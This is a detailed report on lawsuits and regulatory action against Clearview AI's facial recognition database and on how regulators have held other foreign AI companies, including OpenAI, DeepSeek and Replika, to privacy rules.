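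The sums add up quickly. Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, so at the lowest rate 225,000 successful claimants would have used up the whole company:

$225,000,000 ÷ $1,000 = 225,000

The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group that sued Clearview, said in *Illinois Court Rejects Clearview's Attempt to Halt Lawsuit Against Privacy-Destroying Surveillance* (2021) that millions of people in Illinois were affected. How much Clearview could owe them was uncertain because the Illinois Supreme Court has not settled whether judges must award the fixed sums. A 2024 amendment also limits each person to one award when a company collects the same data repeatedly. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has applied the amendment to older cases, which experts expect to shrink settlements. The amendment helps Clearview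 less than most defendants because it couldn't afford even one award per person.

However, BIPA exempts government contractors and banks, which leaves a large gap. When Clearview dropped private customers in May 2020, it kept those for whom it could claim an exemption.

### Is a face search free speech?

Clearview's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It argued that collecting public photographs, analysing them and giving customers the results is speech, so a state cannot make it ask for consent first. Its lawyers included Floyd Abrams, who had represented The New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case.

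Three trial courts refused to dismiss cases against Clearview on First Amendment grounds. In Vermont in 2020, Judge Helen Toor held that the First Amendment did not protect the company from the claim that it had deceived people about removing their pictures, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI loses bid to dismiss biometric privacy suit*. She also rejected its defense under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

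In August 2021 Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson, in Chicago, ruled in the ACLU's case that BIPA's consent rule was "no greater than necessary" to protect people's biometric data. Clearview had complained that the rule would damage its business. She attributed any such damage to Clearview having "blindly created billions of faceprints" without checking whether every state allowed it, according to the digital rights group EFF. Her reply answers the business complaint well, but it doesn't address the harder objection, which succeeded in Alberta, that a consent rule amounts to a ban for a company like Clearview.

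Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman reached the same result in the federal class action in February 2022. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Motion to Dismiss Denied in Class Action* (2022), she accepted that Clearview's work is partly speech but also saw it as conduct that a state may regulate. The face vectors, unlike the photographs, were not public. She thought BIPA was narrow enough because it covers only highly sensitive data and leaves people free to share it.

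BIPA's narrowness also explains why it fared better in court than Alberta's broader consent rule. But the American rulings came at an early stage of the cases, and no appeals court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects Clearview's face vectors.

A California appeals court ruled on a related defence in May 2025. Clearview had invoked the state's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants get lawsuits dismissed quickly if they are meant to silence people on public issues. It argued that its service informs the government's deliberations. The judges held that building a face database and selling it to the police is not protected speech under that law, and that Clearview's interest was commercial, Bloomberg Law reported.

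### What the ACLU settlement requires

The ACLU and five other groups, including organisations for survivors of sexual violence and for sex workers, sued Clearview in an Illinois state court on 28 May 2020. They asked for an injunction, not damages. Clearview tried and failed to have the case dismissed, partly by arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over it. It settled on 4 May 2022 without admitting fault, and Judge Meyerson signed the order a week later.

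ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* contains these main terms:

- Clearview may not give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, paid or free. This ban is permanent.
- It may not give access to state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, or to any private company there, for five years.
- It must keep filtering out photographs with Illinois location data for five years.
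- It must maintain its opt-out for Illinois residents.
- It must delete the face vectors it created before it stopped serving private customers.

The nationwide ban doesn't apply to buyers that BIPA exempts, or where Clearview has met BIPA's consent rules. A bank outside Illinois could probably therefore become a customer. Federal agencies can use the service everywhere, including in Illinois, and so can other states' police. Individual officers may not use it privately, which ended the free personal trials Clearview once offered.

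The deletion term has little effect because the agreement lets Clearview create the same vectors again while it operates under an exemption, and the plaintiffs acknowledge that it will do so or already has. Clearview also had to keep the old copies until its duty to preserve evidence in other lawsuits ended, which has probably not happened yet because the class action is open again.

The opt-out is somewhat better than the ACLU's announcement suggested. Techdirt was right that it covers future scraping, because Clearview must also try to avoid collecting new pictures of people who opt out.

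The settlement turned Clearview AI's policy of not serving private customers into a court order. In 2020 the company could have reversed that policy to win a large retailer's business, but now a judge could punish a reversal as contempt. Clearview said that the settlement did not change its business, which is mostly right because it had already stopped serving private customers. It also said that the settlement confirmed its compliance with Illinois law. That is wrong, because the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) states that the court made no final decision on either side's arguments.

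The agreement names no one to monitor Clearview's compliance and requires no reports or audits. Only the six groups can go back to court if they learn of a breach. This weakness matters less than it would for a deletion order, because outsiders can notice a new corporate customer much more easily than a face left in a database.

The five-year terms expire on 11 May 2027. After that, police in Illinois can buy the service again unless the state changes its law. The private-buyer ban has no end date, but Clearview can ask the court to lift it if a new law allows such sales.

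### Why the class could not get cash

Lawyers filed the first class action even earlier, in a Chicago federal court on 22 January 2020, four days after The New York Times exposed Clearview. A judicial panel eventually sent eleven cases from four federal districts to Judge Coleman. The combined complaint covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, with separate groups for residents of Illinois, California, New York and Virginia.

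The Illinois claims were the strongest. Residents of California, New York and Virginia had to rely on laws on matters such as using someone's picture for profit. No court had yet applied those laws to facial recognition in a final judgment. Everyone else had little more than a claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself.

Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge, mediated between the two sides in 2022. The talks failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large payment and Clearview said it had no money. Andersen looked at its finances and agreed that it could not pay a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars. Investment and government contracts had dried up during the lawsuit. Some lenders also held a security interest in Clearview's technology, so they would be paid first if the company went bankrupt.

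Clearview had an interest in looking poor, but Andersen saw documents supporting its account. If he was right, the company also could not have paid the €60 million in fines that Italy, Greece and France had imposed by the end of 2022.

### How a 23% stake was supposed to work

When talks resumed in February 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a share of Clearview's future instead of cash. It would not own actual shares. It would have a right to money equal to a 23% stake in the company as of 6 September 2023, which later investment could dilute in the same way as the founders' holdings. There were four ways to turn that right into a payment:

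- Clearview lists its shares on a stock exchange.
- Clearview merges or sells itself.
- The class sells its right to an outside investor.
- The class demands cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. This option would expire on 30 September 2027.

A court-appointed settlement master, the retired magistrate judge Sidney Schenkier, would choose between the last two options or wait for a listing or sale. He could inspect Clearview's accounts and interview its managers.

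The figure of $51.75 million is simply 23% of the $225 million valuation, which came from confidential company documents. The cash option may have been worth far less. To produce the same amount, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue over roughly two and a half years:

$51,750,000 ÷ 0.17 ≈ $304,000,000

Its revenue is not public, but its $9.2 million ICE contract would have added at most $1.6 million to the fund.

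Lawyers were to receive 39.1% of whatever the class got, or about $20 million at that valuation. The remaining $31.5 million would go to people who filed valid claims, which the settlement administrator expected to number between 65,000 and 125,000. Claimants from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund each, those from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. The table shows possible payments with 100,000 claims. The division of claimants between states is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out small payments to the lead plaintiffs.

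| Where the claimant lived | Assumed claimants | Shares each | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 30,000 | 10 | about $595 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 40,000 | 5 | about $297 |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 30,000 | 1 | about $59 |

The payments look reasonable only because few people were expected to claim. The class included most of the country, and anyone who didn't formally opt out would have given up the right to sue Clearview over the same conduct, even if they received no payment. Only 1,008 people asked to be excluded.

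### Victims as shareholders

None of the eight people who originally represented the class would accept the deal. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys wanted different things, whether an injunction without damages, litigation to the end that might bankrupt Clearview, or a case against its customers. The lead lawyers found four new representatives in May 2024, a month before they asked Coleman for preliminary approval.

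Sixteen members of the class objected, and so did the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia. They mainly complained that the deal let Clearview carry on. It also gave class members a financial interest in Clearview's growth, since they would be paid more if it sold more searches. One objector, Lee, wrote, "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." Others pointed out that the class might never receive anything.

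On appeal, the states wanted an injunction or, failing that, a way for anyone in the country to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). They told the court they were not asking it to keep the police out of the database.

Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. She reasoned that BIPA could not support a nationwide order, that the ACLU had already won most of what the law could support, and that Clearview would probably go bankrupt if the class did not accept a stake in the company. These are strong arguments. She also treated the small number of objections as a sign of support, which is less convincing. The administrator estimated that its publicity had reached 70% of American adults, but it relied heavily on online advertisements, which many people would have scrolled past.

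### Why the appeals court threw out the approval

Two objectors, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with help from the consumer group Public Citizen. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled in their favour, though not for the reasons that had attracted most attention. In *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge David Hamilton (2026) wrote for three judges that a settlement could be fair even if it left out an injunction and paid the class with a stake in the company.

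The problem was that every representative who approved the ten, five and one shares came from one of the four favoured states. No representative or lawyer had spoken only for people elsewhere, who would receive the least. The groups' interests conflicted because more money for one meant less for another. Hamilton thought the ranking of the claims might well be right, but without separate representation, the court could not tell whether one share was a fair price for the weakest claims or just what was left over.

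Hamilton raised two further concerns for any new deal. The first was that Coleman had never examined Clearview's revenue, so she didn't know what the cash option was worth. He thought Schenkier would probably have to use that option just before it expired if no sale or listing had happened by then, which makes its value more relevant than the headline figure of $51.75 million. The second was the replacement of all eight representatives, which he called a potential "red flag" that Coleman should have considered.

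The case is now back in the district court, where the parties can negotiate again or continue towards trial. By early December 2026, no new settlement or trial date had become public. Clearview's lawyer told the appeals court that the company had begun setting aside the 17% when Coleman approved the deal, but it is unclear what will happen to that money. If there is no settlement, the eleven cases return to their original courts, and Clearview's weak finances could again limit what the plaintiffs can collect.

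### Vermont fails and California waits

Vermont's attorney general sued Clearview in 2020 under the state's consumer protection law. The case survived a free-speech challenge but failed because the state had filed it in the wrong county. The state filed again in April 2025, asking for civil penalties, an end to most of Clearview's activities involving Vermont, and the deletion of Vermonters' photographs.

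Judge Daniel Richardson of Vermont Superior Court dismissed the new case, *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2025), that December. A state court can hear a case against an outside company only if the company has deliberately directed its activities at the state, and he found that Clearview had not. It had no customers in Vermont. It had registered there as a data broker and once offered a local bank a free trial, but he considered these links too slight. Having Vermonters' faces in the database was not enough either, because that connected Clearview to Vermonters rather than to the state itself. A federal court in New Jersey had dismissed another suit on the same ground in June.

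Clearview therefore won in Vermont with much the same argument that failed in British Columbia. Being an American regulator didn't help Vermont. Attorney General Charity Clark complained that the judge had looked for buyers. "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased," she told VTDigger, referring to Vermonters. She said her office was considering its options, but no appeal has come to light. Vermont could presumably still sue in New York, where Clearview has its headquarters.

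The California case, *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, is still pending. In the suit, filed in 2021, Californians allege that Clearview violated their privacy and their right to control the commercial use of their likeness. Several California law enforcement agencies are also defendants. After Clearview lost its anti-SLAPP appeal, the Alameda County court set a jury trial for 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. The trial could be the first time Clearview faces a jury over its scraping.

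### Jurisdiction, private suits and damages

Clearview answered these lawsuits instead of ignoring them because they were brought in the United States. State courts generally have to enforce each other's money judgments, so someone who won damages in Illinois could collect them in New York, whereas a European regulator could not collect a fine there. But the Vermont and New Jersey cases show that a plaintiff also needs a court with power over the company. Illinois courts probably had a better claim to that power because Clearview had sold its service in the state.

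Because private parties could sue, the cases came quickly and were hard to stop. The first class action was filed more than two years before the first large European fine, and the ACLU didn't have to persuade an official to act.

The threat of damages under BIPA probably did the most to change Clearview's behaviour. Facing class actions that could have bankrupted it, the company gave up private customers in May 2020, before any court had ruled against it. But the damages proved too large to collect. The ACLU, which sought no damages, got the only final order, although pressure from the class actions surely helped.

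The ACLU also asked for less than the European regulators did. It let Clearview keep scraping and retain its main customers, so the company could comply without giving up its business. Other states have had similarly limited success through legislation. By March 2025 Clearview had extended its opt-out to twelve states, including Illinois, as they passed privacy laws covering biometric data. The Northern District of Illinois noted that these states had obtained the opt-out without the class settlement. New York was not among the twelve, though its senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

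The class members have received nothing so far, and neither have their lawyers, whose fee depends on the class being paid. The only payments Clearview is publicly known to have agreed to in a settlement still in force are $250,000 for the ACLU's legal costs and $50,000 for online advertisements about the Illinois opt-out.

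## Did action against Clearview's customers work better than action against the company?

Police forces in Sweden, Finland, Canada and Australia all stopped using Clearview, and there is no public sign that any has gone back to using it directly. A regulator can question its own country's police, order them to change their procedures and collect a fine without going to a foreign court. But all four forces had stopped before their regulators ruled against them, and the rulings did not change Clearview's database.

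| Police force | Use ended | Ruling | What the regulator asked for | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 3 March 2020 | 10 February 2021 | Fine of SEK 2.5 million, training, notices to people affected, steps towards erasure | A court upheld the fine |
| Canada (RCMP) | July 2020 | 10 June 2021 | Better training and controls | The RCMP agreed, but rejected the finding |
| Finland | Early 2020 | 20 September 2021 | Reprimand, notices to people affected, a request to Clearview for erasure | None public |
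| Australia (AFP) | 22 January 2020 | December 2021 | Independent review, training | None public |

### Sweden fines its own police

Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in February 2020 after news reports that Swedish police might be using Clearview. It learned that a few officers had downloaded the free app without their managers' approval. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt brottsdatalagen* (2021), five people in the national operations department used it in real cases, both to identify victims of suspected sexual offences against children and to identify unknown people during surveillance of organised crime. Officers in the southern region used it too.

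Swedish police work comes under the Criminal Data Act, not the GDPR. The act allows the police to process biometric data only when "absolutely necessary". IMY found that the police had not considered whether it was, had not assessed the risks beforehand and had not done enough to make staff follow the rules. It fined them SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000), a quarter of the legal maximum. It also gave them until 15 September 2021 to improve training, do what they could to have Clearview erase the pictures officers had uploaded, and inform the people in those pictures where secrecy rules allowed.

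The police appealed only against the fine. They argued that a few people out of 33,000 employees had broken the rules, and that nobody can expect every employee to get everything right. Stockholm's administrative court (Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, 2021) dismissed the appeal on 30 September, less than eight months after IMY's decision. No later appeal ruling or record of payment has come to light, but the money should have been easy to collect because the police, unlike Clearview, are based in Sweden.

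The police told the court that officers stopped the searches immediately after their data protection officer sent out a warning, and never resumed them. IMY pointed out that the searches stopped only after its inquiry began. Both accounts can be true, because the same news reports prompted the warning and the inquiry. The fine came eleven months later, so it can only have discouraged officers from resuming the searches.

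IMY wrote that police searches of unfiltered pictures from the whole open internet probably could not meet the act's necessity test. The court held only that it could not conclude the searches had been necessary, because the police had done no prior legal assessment and there was so little information about how they had used the data. A Swedish police force that did the assessment first could therefore still try to justify a search in a serious child abuse case.

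### Canada's police stop when Clearview leaves

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is the only one of the four forces known to have paid for Clearview. It bought two licences in October 2019 for its child exploitation centre, and officers elsewhere in the force opened 17 free trial accounts. When the federal privacy commissioner asked in January 2020 whether it used Clearview, the RCMP wrongly said no, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). It admitted using Clearview after hackers stole the company's client list.

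The commissioner then recommended that the RCMP stop using the service during his investigation. The RCMP refused, and said it would continue in child exploitation cases and emergencies. Its searches ended that July only because Clearview withdrew from Canada while regulators were investigating the company. In this case, pressure on the company worked better than a request to its customer.

The commissioner also found it hard to establish what the RCMP had done. The force reported 78 uses, but Clearview's records showed 521 searches, so about 85% were unaccounted for:

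(521 − 78) ÷ 521 ≈ 85%

In its *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021), the RCMP said that it had counted investigative files, and that officers often searched several pictures of one victim. That is plausible for the accounts labelled as victim identification, but 488 of the 521 searches came from accounts without that label.

The commissioner concluded in June 2021 that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, because a federal body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP replied that the act doesn't require it to check a supplier's compliance, and that it lacks the expertise to do so. This is a weak excuse for a national police force with its own lawyers, though no regulator had yet ruled against Clearview when the RCMP ran the searches. The commissioner asked Parliament to amend the act to require such checks.

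The RCMP accepted all his recommendations despite rejecting the finding. It had set up a programme in March 2021 to screen new investigative technology, and one of its witnesses told a parliamentary committee in August 2022 that the Clearview report was the "genesis" of the programme, according to openparliament.ca (2022). In February 2024, however, a new commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act and its own guidelines when it chose other tools for online investigations, as Carney (2024) reported. News reports from 2019 and 2020 prompted Dufresne's inquiry, so some of those choices may predate the programme.

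### A self-report in Finland and a review in Australia

In early 2020 a Finnish police unit tested Clearview on pictures of possible child abuse victims. *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman*, a police statement published by the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, says the unit made about 120 searches and got one hit, which it took up with the social authorities. The unit decided that the tool did not suit its work.

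The National Police Board, which was legally responsible for the data, heard about the trial from BuzzFeed News and reported it to the data protection ombudsman in April 2021, about a year after the trial ended. The ombudsman's office reprimanded the board that September and ordered it to notify the people in the pictures if it could identify them and to ask Clearview to erase what the unit had uploaded, according to the EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021). It isn't publicly known whether the board did so or whether Clearview agreed.

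In Australia, the federal police (AFP) and the forces of Victoria, Queensland and South Australia took free trials of Clearview, iTnews reported. The AFP's trial took place in an AFP-led centre that combats child exploitation. Documents obtained by the news site Crikey show that participants were told to stop on 22 January 2020, four days after The New York Times exposed the company. The AFP's press office then denied that the force had used Clearview, because hardly anyone outside the centre knew about the trial.

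The Australian regulator's ruling on the AFP was about procedure. In a decision announced on 16 December 2021, Commissioner Angelene Falk found that the force should have completed a privacy impact assessment before the trial and lacked the systems to ensure this (OAIC, 2021). The AFP had already tightened its rules on free trials and appointed somebody to evaluate software. Falk was not satisfied that this would prevent a repeat, so she ordered an independent review and new training (iTnews, *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*).

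Falk's ruling gave the AFP less reason to reject Clearview than the Canadian commissioner gave the RCMP, because it didn't say that buying from a company that breaks privacy law is itself unlawful. The AFP stayed on friendly terms with the company, which Falk's order didn't forbid. Crikey (2023) found that in July 2022 Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, gave a 30-minute presentation to the heads of Australian and New Zealand child protection units at the invitation of an AFP manager.

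Some officers also turned to Clearview's competitors. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police officers using more online face search tools* reported 742 connections from inside the AFP to the face search engine PimEyes and 35 to a similar site, FaceCheck.ID, over about eight months. The force thought up to ten of the uses were for operational work, against its internal guidelines.

Most of the evidence that the four forces stopped using Clearview comes from the forces themselves, so it calls for some caution. The RCMP and the AFP had both wrongly denied using Clearview, and the Finnish board didn't know what its officers were doing. The AFP centre kept no records of access to the service. The RCMP case is the most certain, because Clearview closed the accounts.

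### The Dutch warn customers who may not exist

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine on Clearview in September 2024, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, also addressed possible customers. Clearview breaks the law, Wolfsen said, "and this makes using the services of Clearview illegal". Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* quotes Wolfsen's warning that Dutch organisations that used Clearview could expect "hefty fines".

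No fine on a Dutch user of Clearview is publicly known, and there may be no such users. Clearview's chief legal officer told TNW that the company had no customers in the Netherlands or anywhere else in the EU. The warning is therefore a deterrent, and its success is hard to measure because organisations that decide against using Clearview have no reason to announce it.

Wolfsen and the Canadian commissioner both hold the customer responsible for the supplier's breach. The Swedish approach looks safer in court. IMY judged only what the police had done with the pictures, so the police could not argue in their defence that Clearview was outside European law. The same reasoning would cover PimEyes or any other service that searches unfiltered pictures from the web.

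### Which markets did regulators close?

Clearview says on its website that it does not offer its technology in the EU, the UK, Australia or Canada, JURIST reported. Regulators were mainly responsible for only one of these exits.

| Market | What Clearview gave up | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Its contracts, including the RCMP's, in July 2020 | The joint investigation |
| EU | A few trial accounts, in March 2020 | Bad publicity |
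| Australia | Trials with four police forces, over by March 2020 | Bad publicity |
| United Kingdom | Trials that produced 721 searches in 2019 and 2020 | Unclear |
| Private buyers in the United States | Most of its private business, in May 2020 | Lawsuits under Illinois law |

The causes overlap. IMY had opened an inquiry into the police, not the company, a few weeks before Clearview closed its European accounts. Clearview said it stopped offering the service in Australia soon after the regulator's investigation began, but the OAIC dates the last police trials to March 2020, four months before it opened a joint investigation with the British regulator. Clearview may have been referring to earlier questions from the OAIC. The instruction to the AFP's officers came even earlier, four days after the newspaper exposé, which is the obvious explanation for it.

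Clearview also lost very little revenue in most of these places. The Swedish, Finnish and Australian police were using free trials, and no European force is known to have paid for the product. Some would probably have become paying customers, but the Finnish unit didn't want the tool after trying it.

The rulings probably matter more for keeping Clearview out. The best evidence is from Australia, where some officers openly want the service. Senior AFP officials argued in 2023 for access to tools like Clearview. Jon Rouse, the former AFP manager who had invited Ton-That to speak, complained that an effective ban left police "working with one arm tied behind their backs", according to Crikey. The AFP once had the service for free and still doesn't buy it, presumably because of the law, or at least to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it again.

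### Meanwhile, in Washington

None of this affected the American police forces and federal agencies that provide most of Clearview's business. In 2022, a year after the rulings on the four foreign forces, Clearview still counted 3,100 American law enforcement clients. Its contract with the immigration agency ICE alone is worth $9.2 million.

ICE can afford much more. Its budget for 2025 was $28.7 billion, nearly three times that of 2024, with at least $56.25 billion more over the following three years, according to Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026). The Clearview contract equals about 0.03% of the 2025 budget:

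$9,200,000 ÷ $28,700,000,000 ≈ 0.03%

A single American contract of that size is easily worth more to Clearview than the two licences it lost at the RCMP. Smaller agencies are buying too. The Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts, without competing bids, for missing-person investigations (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*).

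Clearview doesn't publish its revenue or losses, so outsiders can't tell how much the foreign exits cost it. The available valuations do not suggest a collapse. A funding round reported in July 2021 valued the company at $130 million, and the American class settlement used a figure of $225 million for January 2024. These figures come from different kinds of sources, so they show only a rough trend. They also show little about cash, which ran short during the American class action as investment and government contracts dried up. That suggests the lawsuits at home did more financial damage than the loss of some free trials abroad.

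The foreign rulings did not quickly lead to a change in Clearview's leadership either. Ton-That was still chief executive in September 2023, about two years after most of the rulings, though he has since left.

### Local pictures, foreign searches

Banning a country's police from using Clearview doesn't remove that country's residents from the database. ICE officers and Clearview's police customers in Latin America can still search for a Swede whose holiday pictures the company has copied. They answer to other governments, and the Swedish regulator has no more power over them than over Clearview.

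Local police can also benefit from searches they are not allowed to run themselves. In July and August 2023, the American agency Homeland Security Investigations led Operation Renewed Hope, a review of unsolved child abuse cases. The Australian Federal Police (AFP) and Queensland police took part, with officers from more than a dozen other countries. The Americans used Clearview on pictures from an Interpol database to which the AFP contributes case material. The operation produced 311 referrals for identified victims, including one Australian.

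The AFP told Crikey that it does not use Clearview "or use any other agency to do so on our behalf", but confirmed that it had supplied material to the Interpol database. Both statements can be accurate, because the AFP gave its pictures to Interpol and the Americans chose the software. The headline of IAPP's *Investigation finds Clearview AI still used by Australian police* (2024) is therefore somewhat misleading. The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein called the practice "arbitraging jurisdictions". During the trial of 2019 and 2020, AFP officers had apparently run Clearview searches for foreign police, according to documents that Crikey obtained.

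In an internal email about a television interview, Queensland police warned that "there are risks in us doing an interview" because the Americans had used Clearview, and a briefing note said that officers would not mention it.

The benefits of such operations make the practice hard to oppose. In another operation, partners of the child protection organisation ICMEC identified 110 missing or abused children and arrested eight people, using Clearview to generate leads. Neither total shows how many children the police would have found without Clearview, since both operations relied on several tools and many investigators. But few regulators would want to tell a police force to withhold pictures of an unidentified victim because an American colleague might run the face through Clearview.

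A narrower rule could let police forces share the pictures if they record which tools their partners use and ask for any uploads to be deleted. No regulator is known to have tried this with Clearview. The Swedish and Finnish erasure orders covered only pictures that the countries' own officers had uploaded, and erasing even those depended on Clearview's cooperation.

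## Are other AI developers based abroad easier to hold to the rules?

Most other foreign AI developers are easier to hold to the rules because they want local users, and a regulator can cut off their access to them. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of an Italian ban, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek changed its privacy practices to return to South Korea's app stores. Clearview has no European users to lose. Fines have worked less well, even against companies with local users. An Italian court annulled OpenAI's fine, and Uber's €825 million fine is on hold while the company appeals. The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over companies that sell AI in Europe, but its ban on scraping faces probably doesn't apply to Clearview's current business.

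### OpenAI changed its product and kept its money

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an EU office, so any national regulator could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a security flaw let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's Garante banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service by the end of the month.

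Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante later accused it of failing to run a public information campaign that was also required. Even so, no European regulator got Clearview to do as much in several years.

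In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to advertise in the Italian media for six months. OpenAI went to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine on condition that the company guarantee the full amount, and OpenAI provided the guarantee in May 2025. The guarantor had to pay on first demand, so until the final judgment Italy had much better security for this fine than for Clearview's €20 million fine.

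The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* explains the reasoning. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment in February 2024, which made Ireland the lead authority under the one-stop shop. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The judge held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante made its decision almost nine months after Ireland became the lead authority.

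That rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company change regulators during an investigation. Other European authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. By March 2026 none had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and no such decision has been reported since. OpenAI owes nothing for now, though the Garante could try to challenge the judgment.

Ireland has had some success without fines. Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X to the High Court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both companies have offices in Dublin, so they would find it hard to ignore an Irish court's orders.

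### Replika's age checks

Luka, a San Francisco company, makes Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because the app had no real age check and could send children sexual content.

Luka introduced age checks, but the Garante still found them inadequate when it fined the company €5 million in April 2025. It also found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing personal data and that its privacy notice was poor. Luka is not known to have paid the fine.

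Luka had no EU establishment, so Italy would have much the same difficulty collecting this fine as it has with Clearview's. But Luka sells subscriptions to consumers, partly through Apple and Google, which collect the money and pass on Luka's share. An authority could perhaps seize that share before it leaves Europe. No regulator is known to have tried, and the company could respond by leaving the market.

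### DeepSeek and the app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. The Garante asked what it did with Italians' data, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Clearview had made the same argument, but DeepSeek had a much weaker factual basis for it, because Italians had been downloading its app. On 29 January the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the next day the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

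The Italian ban on DeepSeek was still in place in March 2026, but Italian companies can use DeepSeek's models without sending it any data, because it publishes them for anyone to download and a company can run one on its own computers. The Cross-Border Data Forum therefore overstates the ban's effect when it calls DeepSeek "effectively excluded from the Italian market".

South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 at the regulator's suggestion, although people who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their questions, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek stopped sending the questions to one Chinese company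 and revised its privacy policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

It isn't clear why DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean regulator but not with Italy's, the Garante. The Korean regulator offered it a quick way to restore its service, and a suspension that DeepSeek had accepted was less confrontational than a ban. But the Garante had offered OpenAI a way to restore its service too, so a company's priorities may matter as much as the regulator's method.

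In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's rules on sending data to China or withdraw its app from Germany. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to consider her report but didn't have to agree with it, and neither is known to have removed the app in response. Reporting an app this way avoids the need to collect a fine in China, but it lets two American companies decide whether the app stays available.

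### Uber can appeal, but it can't disappear

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000, about 27 times Clearview's Dutch fine. Uber isn't mainly an AI developer, but its case shows what the AP can do to an American company with an office in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP found that Uber had let software suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without human involvement. The case began with a complaint in France, which went to the AP because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

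The fine equals 1.85% of Uber's annual turnover, about 46% of the legal maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber called it disproportionate and said it would appeal. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber also disputed that software had ever removed drivers permanently and said only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

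Uber's fine is suspended during its appeal, and Dutch appeals usually take years, according to Insurance Business' *Uber slammed with $966 million fine over privacy case* (2026). Uber may well get the fine reduced. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

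Still, Uber has to win in court to avoid paying, whereas Clearview has avoided paying without turning up. If Uber loses, the Dutch state can collect the money because the company has an office in the Netherlands. A local office therefore makes payment likely, but only after a long process, as Ireland's mostly uncollected fines also show.

### Which levers moved which companies?

| Lever | Cases | Result so far | Main weakness |
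|---|---|---|---|
| Local office | Uber; Meta and X in Ireland | Meta paused its AI training and X stopped; Uber's fine is on hold | Long appeals, and a company can choose its lead regulator |
| Access to users | OpenAI and Luka in Italy | OpenAI changed its product quickly; Luka did so only in part | No use against a company without local users |
| App stores | DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany | Changes in South Korea, no app in Italy's stores, no known removal in Germany | Websites and downloaded models remain |
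| Payment firms | None known among these companies | Untested | Works only if local customers pay |
| Hosting firms | None known among these companies | Untested | The host may be abroad too |
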